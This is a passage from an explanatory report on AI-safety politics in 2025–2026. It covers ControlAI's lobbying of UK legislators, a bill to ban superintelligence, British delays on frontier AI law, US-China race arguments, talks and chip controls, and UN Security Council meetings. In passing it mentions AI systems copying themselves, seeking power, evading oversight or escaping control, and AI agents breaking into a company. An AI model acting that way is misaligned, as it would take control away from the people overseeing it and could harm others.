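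She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before anyone uses them. Legislators can easily repeat the comparison to constituents, which she considers essential. It is less useful for writing a law. Engineers know what load a bridge must bear, but there is no agreed test for whether people could keep control of a superintelligent system, so applying the same standard strictly would amount to a ban.

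Legislators could also hear the opposing view from Yann LeCun, who spoke to Parliament's all-party group on AI on 26 January 2026 (CMS, *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). García Martínez found that a legislator's background, such as training in computer science or an interest in environmental problems, affected a meeting more than party did.

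### How fast the campaign grew

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 legislators, and one in three of them had signed. By February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, 126 to legislators in person and the rest to their staff. MPs accounted for 42 per cent of these briefings, peers for 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22 per cent. She says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. Once she had 40 or 50, they began to introduce their colleagues, and the campaign grew faster.

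The campaign had 125 signatures on 5 May 2026, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, so roughly 7 per cent of MPs had signed. About 48.5 per cent of the legislators who had not supported the campaign before a meeting did so afterwards. That rate leaves out everyone who ignored the emails, and people who accept a meeting about the dangers of AI are probably easier to persuade than those who don't.

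These are the campaign's own figures. The forum post's writers disclose that some ControlAI staff helped found their group and that ControlAI commented on their draft. Press reports such as City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* confirm that prominent people signed, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page also names supporters, including a former minister for AI, so outsiders can at least check who they are. Nobody independent seems to have watched the briefings or asked those who refused for their reasons.

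The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. But ControlAI's total includes members of the devolved legislatures, whom the three campaigns below did not count, and it looks less exceptional without those members.

| Campaign | Supporters at Westminster | Time taken | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 70 |
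| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | About 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI needed far fewer people than Friends of the Earth did for the Big Ask, and its subject was much less familiar to MPs than climate change or Europe. But it gained about 23 supporters a year per person working on Parliament, close to the rate for the People's Pledge and no better than Zero Hour's. The Big Ask led to an act of Parliament, and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum. The writers acknowledge that ControlAI has achieved nothing comparable to that referendum.

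### What a signature shows

Legislators who sign take a position but risk little. Signing doesn't bind them to vote for a bill, and nearly half of the Westminster supporters are peers, who never face an election. ControlAI also chose whom to approach, at first partly by their interest in AI, so the list is not a representative sample of opinion in Parliament. Early signatories risked more than those who signed after a hundred colleagues had, so the momentum that García Martínez describes makes each new signature weaker evidence of conviction.

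She replies that a problem has to become common knowledge before anyone can deal with it. A legislator who privately worries about superintelligence may stay silent for fear of looking foolish, and a public list shows that others worry too. Supporters can then ask questions, propose amendments and eventually vote. This is plausible, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes the campaign similarly, as a series of steps from a first email to action in Parliament. The claim can be tested because Parliament publishes what its members do.

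An early test came in March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and supporter of the campaign, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored this specific power, at most about a quarter of the number who had signed the campaign's general statement by May. An amendment doesn't need many sponsors, so others may have been willing to vote for it.

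The critical forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* grants that talking about extinction worked for ControlAI with parliamentarians, but argues that it gives most people little they can act on. One legislator made the same complaint halfway through a briefing: "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now suggests next steps earlier in the conversation.

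### Debates, questions and a bill to ban superintelligence

When MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025, they raised concerns beyond ControlAI's. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), one speaker objected that the AI Security Institute had shifted its focus from bias and discrimination to crime and national security.

Debate in the House of Lords came closer to the campaign's subject. On 8 January 2026 a peer urged the government to publicly recognise the threat from superintelligence, citing Amodei's estimate of the danger and the film *Ex Machina*, according to Westminster Brief, a website that reproduces debates. On 26 January another peer cited better authorities when questioning a minister. The same website shows that he quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", and the AI Security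 Institute on "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Parts of the British state had by then described the risk in terms that campaigners could use to press ministers.

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK, and let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors", the resources that could help someone build it.

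Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition, under which superintelligence would be a system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This is closer to loss of control than the American bill's definition, which compares systems with human ability, and it wouldn't cover a model just because it was highly capable. But a regulator would have to judge, before a system was built, whether it could defeat the authorities. A hacking tool that let criminals paralyse a ministry might also qualify, even if it did exactly what they told it to.

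Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer that year. They asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures, because it names a bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

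Bills from backbench MPs rarely become law without government support. This one was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much further. Sobel had a more modest aim, writing in an article that July that the bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats".

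Other politicians raised the subject without asking for a ban. On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The former minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. He was responding to the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger at Anthropic, which would have reached MPs even without ControlAI.

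Two committees then asked for legislation. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses, called for an AI bill because of the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to human rights. That framing can include people harmed by an algorithm as well as by a catastrophe. Kamala Harris had wanted a similarly broad framing at the time of Sunak's summit.

On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published a more detailed case in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including legal powers to examine models, controls on how companies train models and use them internally, compulsory incident reports, and a power to stop. The controls on internal use would cover AI that helps to build its successors. The MPs argued that people won't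 adopt AI they don't trust, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. They were appealing to the government's interest in growth, which was one of its main reasons for regulating lightly.

### Why Britain has no frontier AI law

The government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to "place requirements" on developers of the most powerful models. A draft bill was due by the end of that year. Twenty months after the speech there was neither a bill nor a consultation, as Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* complained.

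Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in Munich in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that people must avoid it "at all costs". He was speaking days after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. By June he had postponed a short bill that would have required companies to submit their models to the AI Security Institute for testing. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reports that the government wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid deterring investment. Kyle planned a "comprehensive" bill instead, which would also cover copyright. Technology companies and musicians were in a bitter dispute over copyright, so including it could delay the safety provisions.

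When 100 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement in December 2025, Kyle's former department answered that existing regulators already covered AI. They did cover many uses, such as a bank's lending decisions, but none was responsible for whether a developer could control its next model.

In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider binding rules if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He noted that Britain had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. It is reasonable to see whether a voluntary system works if ministers say what would count as failure. The next month Anthropic withheld a model. The Trump administration also temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models, according to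 Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Britain had put off a testing law partly to stay close to Washington. Such a law might not have prevented the interruption, since a company can hardly obey two governments that give opposite orders.

Testing had resumed by 12 October, when Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with "loss-of-control" risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She said even the duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, such as a hospital or a power company. In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko proposed amendments to give the AI Security Institute legal powers, according to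 Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government had meanwhile rejected an emergency kill switch.

### Burnham before the committee chairs

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that the world was at a "tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of AI. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute said that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute added that it remained "highly uncertain", according to Lynch and Corbett in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Burnham's office left this caution out of its published summary, which described AI as "advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control".

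Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also mentions another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier models, strengthening cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of that money can count as a commitment on loss of control. The compact would need US agreement, and Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts his position with that of Trump, who has dismissed international guardrails.

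ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office and given it a draft bill, so the campaign may have helped to prepare Burnham. But he named other influences. He credited Narayan with improving ministers' understanding, relied on the institute's letter, and had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier. Like Sunak in 2023, he had heard the warning from the heads of the laboratories. A cyberattack that week on the Department for Work and Pensions, carried out with AI tools according to Burnham, also made the subject hard to avoid.

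The companies have had far more access to ministers than the campaigners have. In government disclosures for the 15 months to December 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison somewhat overstates the industry's influence because ControlAI mainly approaches backbenchers, but ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time.

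Burnham accepted that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). But the law he promised was the cyber security bill, which tightens the rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, which they could decline.

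## Washington and Beijing: from winning the race to talks on superintelligence

American politicians who don't want to slow AI down usually argue that China would keep developing it anyway. By 2025, beating China was the stated aim of US policy on AI. Yet in 2026 Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times, started talks on the risks of AI and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. Neither has offered to slow down, and three days before they met in November, the United States tightened its limits on the chips that Chinese companies can use.

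### How winning became American policy

The policy is older than Trump's second term. American governments had long tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of their rivals in important technologies. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, as Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* recounts. That October the Commerce Department restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The department cited Chinese weapons programmes and human rights abuses, reasons that did not depend on a belief in AGI.

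Two years later, AGI itself had become the goal. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body, reports to Congress every year. The first recommendation in its November 2024 report was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission proposed multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, but its recommendation included no condition about keeping such a system under control.

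Trump's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It said the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI and compared this to the space race. It called for research on how models work and how to control them, partly because the armed forces can't rely on unpredictable systems. It also called for government experts to test frontier models for national security risks. But it treated control as something that helps a country win, and did not discuss what to do if a model proved hard to control while China was close behind.

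### China's aims in its own documents

Xi's government published its first proposal for governing AI worldwide, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, the government asks developers to keep AI under human control. It also opposes technological barriers that stop other countries from developing AI, which is almost certainly a complaint about American chip controls.

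A Chinese national standards committee was more specific in its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, which listed the risk that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. Ministers in Seoul had described some of the same behaviour four months earlier, in a statement that China did not sign. The second version of the framework, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance and does not bind developers.

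In July 2025, three days after Trump's plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at the same conference a year later, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. China would find many allies there among countries without a frontier developer. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI altogether. These proposals clearly serve China's interests, though its officials may still mean what they say about safety.

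It is less clear that Beijing is racing towards the same goal. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) sees the plan as reflecting China's emphasis on the digital economy, which Chinese planners consider the key to future growth. The plan's main targets are for AI adoption. By 2027, for example, more than 70 per cent of the relevant market should have adopted AI agents and the newest smart devices. The plan contains nothing like the American commission's call to acquire AGI first.

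Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has said he is aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. Using AI throughout an economy also requires strong models and many chips, so an American official could not tell from China's spending alone whether it was planning to spread AI or racing to superintelligence. The documents suggest that China's leaders want to catch up and to profit, and have not based national policy on reaching superintelligence first. They could change their minds, and would have good reason not to say so.

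### A race that may create itself

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race is partly a story. American executives, officials and commentators described a contest with China for decisive power through AGI when there was little evidence that China had entered one. People in Washington use the story to argue against regulation. Officials in Beijing hear that the United States wants dominance and see the chip controls as proof, which gives them reason to invest in their own chips and models. Americans can then cite that investment as evidence that the race was real all along.

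The Manhattan Project, the commission's own analogy, is a precedent. Scientists joined it because they feared a German atomic bomb. Germany never came close to building one, and the Americans continued the project after their intelligence officers learned this.

Some Chinese scholars agree with much of this. The AI Safety in China newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued before the May 2026 summit that talk of an "AI race" weakens the incentives for safety and increases mistrust. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sees a paradox in which each country seeks security through a technological lead and both end up less secure. These scholars do not speak for their government, but they share its interest in this view, because Americans use the race to justify the chip controls.

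The main difficulty with Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is that even a race that began as a story becomes real once people have acted on it for long enough. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that by May 2026 the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents. Neither government would stop competing just because it learned how the competition began. The argument is also hard to test, since nobody knows what China would have built if American officials had never spoken of a race. It works better as advice for the future, because it implies that each new declaration of a race makes an agreement harder to reach.

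### Why winning might not be worth it

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against racing in *The Manhattan Trap*, which appeared soon after the commission's recommendation. They accept, for the sake of argument, race supporters' beliefs that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally. They then give three reasons why these beliefs make racing a bad idea.

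1. A government that expects to lose everything when its rival finishes has a reason to attack before that happens, so the race makes war between great powers more likely.
2. Developers in a hurry are more likely to lose control, and a system powerful enough to defeat another country's armed forces could also threaten its own makers.
3. If the United States won and kept control, a few officials would hold power that courts and legislators might be unable to check. The race could destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

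Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would prefer that both hold back, and races only because it does not trust the other to do so.

Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose the United States values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 | 0 |
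| United States races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that China holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 50 per cent. If American leaders become more worried about losing control, and so value racing alone at 1 and a joint race at 0.5, holding back is better whenever *p* is above 20 per cent. But if they value racing alone at 4, racing is better whatever *p* is, and they are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

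The more a government believes in the danger, the less it needs to trust its rival. Talks between the two countries could therefore reduce the pressure to race, even without a treaty, by convincing each side that the other also fears the danger.

The argument fails if leaders accept only half of the researchers' case, as Trump does. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. But he has dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax. To someone who holds both views, the first and third dangers remain, but winning alone looks much better than 2. Even a leader who feared losing control might find it hard to put *p* at 20 per cent without being able to see inside Chinese data centres.

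### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also opposes a Manhattan Project for AI, but it does not rely on trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement of 2023. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, now at Meta, ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

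Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a government that sees a rival close to building superintelligence has reason to sabotage the project. If the project succeeds, the rival may dominate everyone else, and if the rival loses control of it, everyone may suffer. The government could begin with spying and covert interference in the training of a model, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missiles. Since every major power can do some of this, none can safely make an all-out attempt to build superintelligence. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the situation between the great powers. To make it more stable, they propose that governments spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and eventually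 allow inspections. They also propose tighter security to keep chips and model weights from terrorists, and more chip production at home.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. Nuclear deterrence depends on everyone being able to notice an attack, but nobody outside a laboratory can tell when an ordinary training run turns into a bid for dominance. Satellite photographs don't show better algorithms. A government might start a war over a project that was only building a better chatbot, but if it waits for proof it might act too late, especially if AI systems are already improving themselves. Sabotage may also only delay a project and lead its owners to hide the next one.

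AI agents could also cause damage by themselves, and Xiao warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A government that expects sabotage would be quicker to make that mistake. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might reasonably have suspected the US government. Deterrence would therefore require a quick and credible way for either side to tell the other that an incident was an accident, and the two governments began to discuss one in 2026.

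### Geneva, Lima and Busan

The two governments agreed in November 2023 that they needed formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results "modest". The meeting produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, although the Americans described the discussion as "candid and constructive" and the Chinese as "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

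In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, in the Slovak newspaper Pravda, quotes the White House statement, and Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì* notes that the Chinese government's account repeated the point. The understanding included no way to verify compliance, and it probably required neither leader to change plans, since there was no sign that either planned to let a machine launch missiles.

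Official talks on AI risk then stopped for about two years. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Xi listed AI among the areas where the two countries could work together, placing it between money laundering and infectious diseases. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) reported that it was unclear how the White House responded.

### Beijing, May 2026

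The talks resumed after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, called discussions on AI one of the visit's three most important achievements. But the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists aircraft, soybeans, beef, poultry and rare earths and does not mention AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between governments.

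Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Anthropic, for example, was withholding its Mythos model from general release so that hackers could not exploit it. Misuse by such groups is the easiest risk for two governments to discuss, because neither has to admit that its own laboratories might be dangerous. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, suggested a wider agenda when he said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Chinese think tank, cited the *International AI Safety Report* and warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

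The two sides also had different ideas about who would set the standards. Bessent doubted that there would be any talks if China were leading, and said the United States would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Cai wrote the same day that China would not accept being "folded passively" into American rules for assessing risk. She wanted both countries to share incident reports and testing methods with each other.

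Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. In July, they were reportedly set for September (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States. Tian, in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*, judged this one of Beijing's clearest statements on the subject.

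### One dialogue under two names

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place during trade talks shortly before Xi visited Washington in late September. As a result, the officials responsible for discussing AI risk were also negotiating tariffs. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had suggested in May that discussing sensitive subjects such as chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

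During Xi's visit, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In the American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue is a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the channel is for "SI incidents". In the Chinese version, from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), both concern "artificial intelligence".

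Trump had announced on 22 September that his administration would rename AI "super intelligence", and told the UN General Assembly that he hoped other countries would follow. He finds the new term more accurate because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House then said that Xi had agreed to use it, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term. China did not object to Trump's name for the dialogue but kept using its own.

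American officials now use "superintelligence" for any AI, including the chips they regulate, while researchers reserve the word for systems that do not exist yet. As a result, officials no longer have a separate word for the systems that worry people most. When Bessent speaks of a dialogue on superintelligence, he may mean today's chatbots. A legislator who wants to ban superintelligence now has to explain that the ban would not cover everything the White House calls by that name.

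The announcement left out most of what would make the incident channel work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no date for opening it, and that neither government had clarified which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. The missing definition matters because a company whose model escapes during a test may want to keep this secret, and so may its government, since reporting the accident would reveal to a rival how advanced the model is. Armstrong and colleagues found this problem in their model of an AI race, where knowing a rival's position can make the race more dangerous.

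Still, the agenda had grown since May. Bessent said that future talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents as well as cyber and biological weapons. At the White House, Xi said both countries had a duty to make sure that AI developed "under human control". Trump said before their meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*

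Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent, in a speech about a week before the next summit, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was quoting a public speech. Such an exchange could be more useful than the channel, because tests can reveal a problem before there is an incident to report.

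### The chip rule of 16 November

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to chips. Earlier rules mainly restricted the shipment of advanced chips to Chinese companies, which could still rent computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

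The new rule requires a licence from anyone who knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. It applies worldwide and, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), also covers chips a data centre already owns if the owner later rents them to such customers. Exporters now also need licences to send certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

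The limit equals the computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 750 of them would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, and about ten years to reach the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The rule therefore affects projects much smaller than training a frontier model. It exempts systems that recommend products or videos. A company might get round the limit by renting from several unconnected data centres, though that would suit running a finished model better than training a new one.

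The department said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent took a harder line. Bessent leads the talks with China on AI risk and also runs the Treasury, which helped write the latest restrictions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected and that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

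Amodei had argued in Davos that withholding chips would allow American companies to slow down. Bessent instead wants the lead because he thinks American frontier laboratories are the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. "We must stay ahead," he said after the summit. He has not offered to use any of the extra time for safety work, and the rule does not provide for it. Trump himself pointed out another weakness of the policy when he said that China makes chips too and "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best chip they can still buy with a licence, as they try to develop their own.

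### Shenzhen: what each side says it agreed

On 20 November, the day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes both statements. Only the first clearly covers a drone choosing a single target.

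The Chinese account, in Global Times (2026), does not mention military decisions. Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". That broad principle could cover the military understanding Bessent described, but only the US has announced that understanding, whereas both countries announced the nuclear one in 2024.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
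|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence"; China respects the American choice |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September; no opening date | Agreed in September |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control; nothing specific to the armed forces |
| Shared rules | "Joint guardrails", without details | Closer communication and coordination on AI safety |
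| Chip controls | Needed to stay ahead | A source of friction; China opposes them |

Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or who would check it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. They would have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a person must do. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software is involved but has little control. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, which will make the question of human control more pressing. Even a strict rule would apply only to armed forces and would not cover a model that escapes from a company's data centre.

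Trump's own announcement was vaguer but in one way more surprising. He said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super," and added that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump had also called the danger a hoax, so his remarks at least acknowledged it and arguably took a position on it. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the same summit he opposed global rules on AI. He gave no date for the guardrails and did not say what they would contain, so they do not yet bind either country to anything.

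Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called the meeting the friendliest of the year but expected no substantive change from summits. "We need not harbour excessive illusions," he said. The incident channel is the closest the three meetings came to a commitment, and in November Bessent still said the two countries were establishing it.

### Waiting for Miami

As of early December 2026, Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). In July, sources told Patrick (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026) that the United States was cutting back the summit's agenda and saw the event mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

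Trade will take up some of the time the presidents could spend on AI. The two sides still have to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce expires on 10 January. The new Congress meets that month, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls. If the presidents turn to AI, they could make progress without agreeing on any new principle by opening the incident channel and settling on a list of accidents each side must report.

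## The UN Security Council and the EU leaders' meeting: the same warning, two receptions

On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's talks at the White House, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that people might lose control of AI. The ministers and ambassadors there argued about who should govern AI. Geoffrey Hinton gave the same warning to the leaders of the EU's 27 countries in Dublin on 13 November. Afterwards, the leaders talked mostly about how Europe could build more AI and who would represent them in peace talks on Ukraine.

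### Four meetings of the Security Council

The Council has 15 members and is responsible for international peace and security. Its resolutions can bind every UN member, but any of the five permanent members can veto them. The United States and China, whose companies lead in frontier AI, are both permanent members, so either could block a binding resolution on it.

The Council met at least four times on AI between 2023 and 2026.

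| Date | Country in the chair | Outside speakers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Britain | Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun, then at Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford |
| September 2026 | France | Altman; Amodei; Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face; Bengio |

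At the Security Council's first meeting on AI risks, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. China was talking about control more than three months before the Bletchley summit. The United States was concerned about what governments might do with AI that worked as intended.

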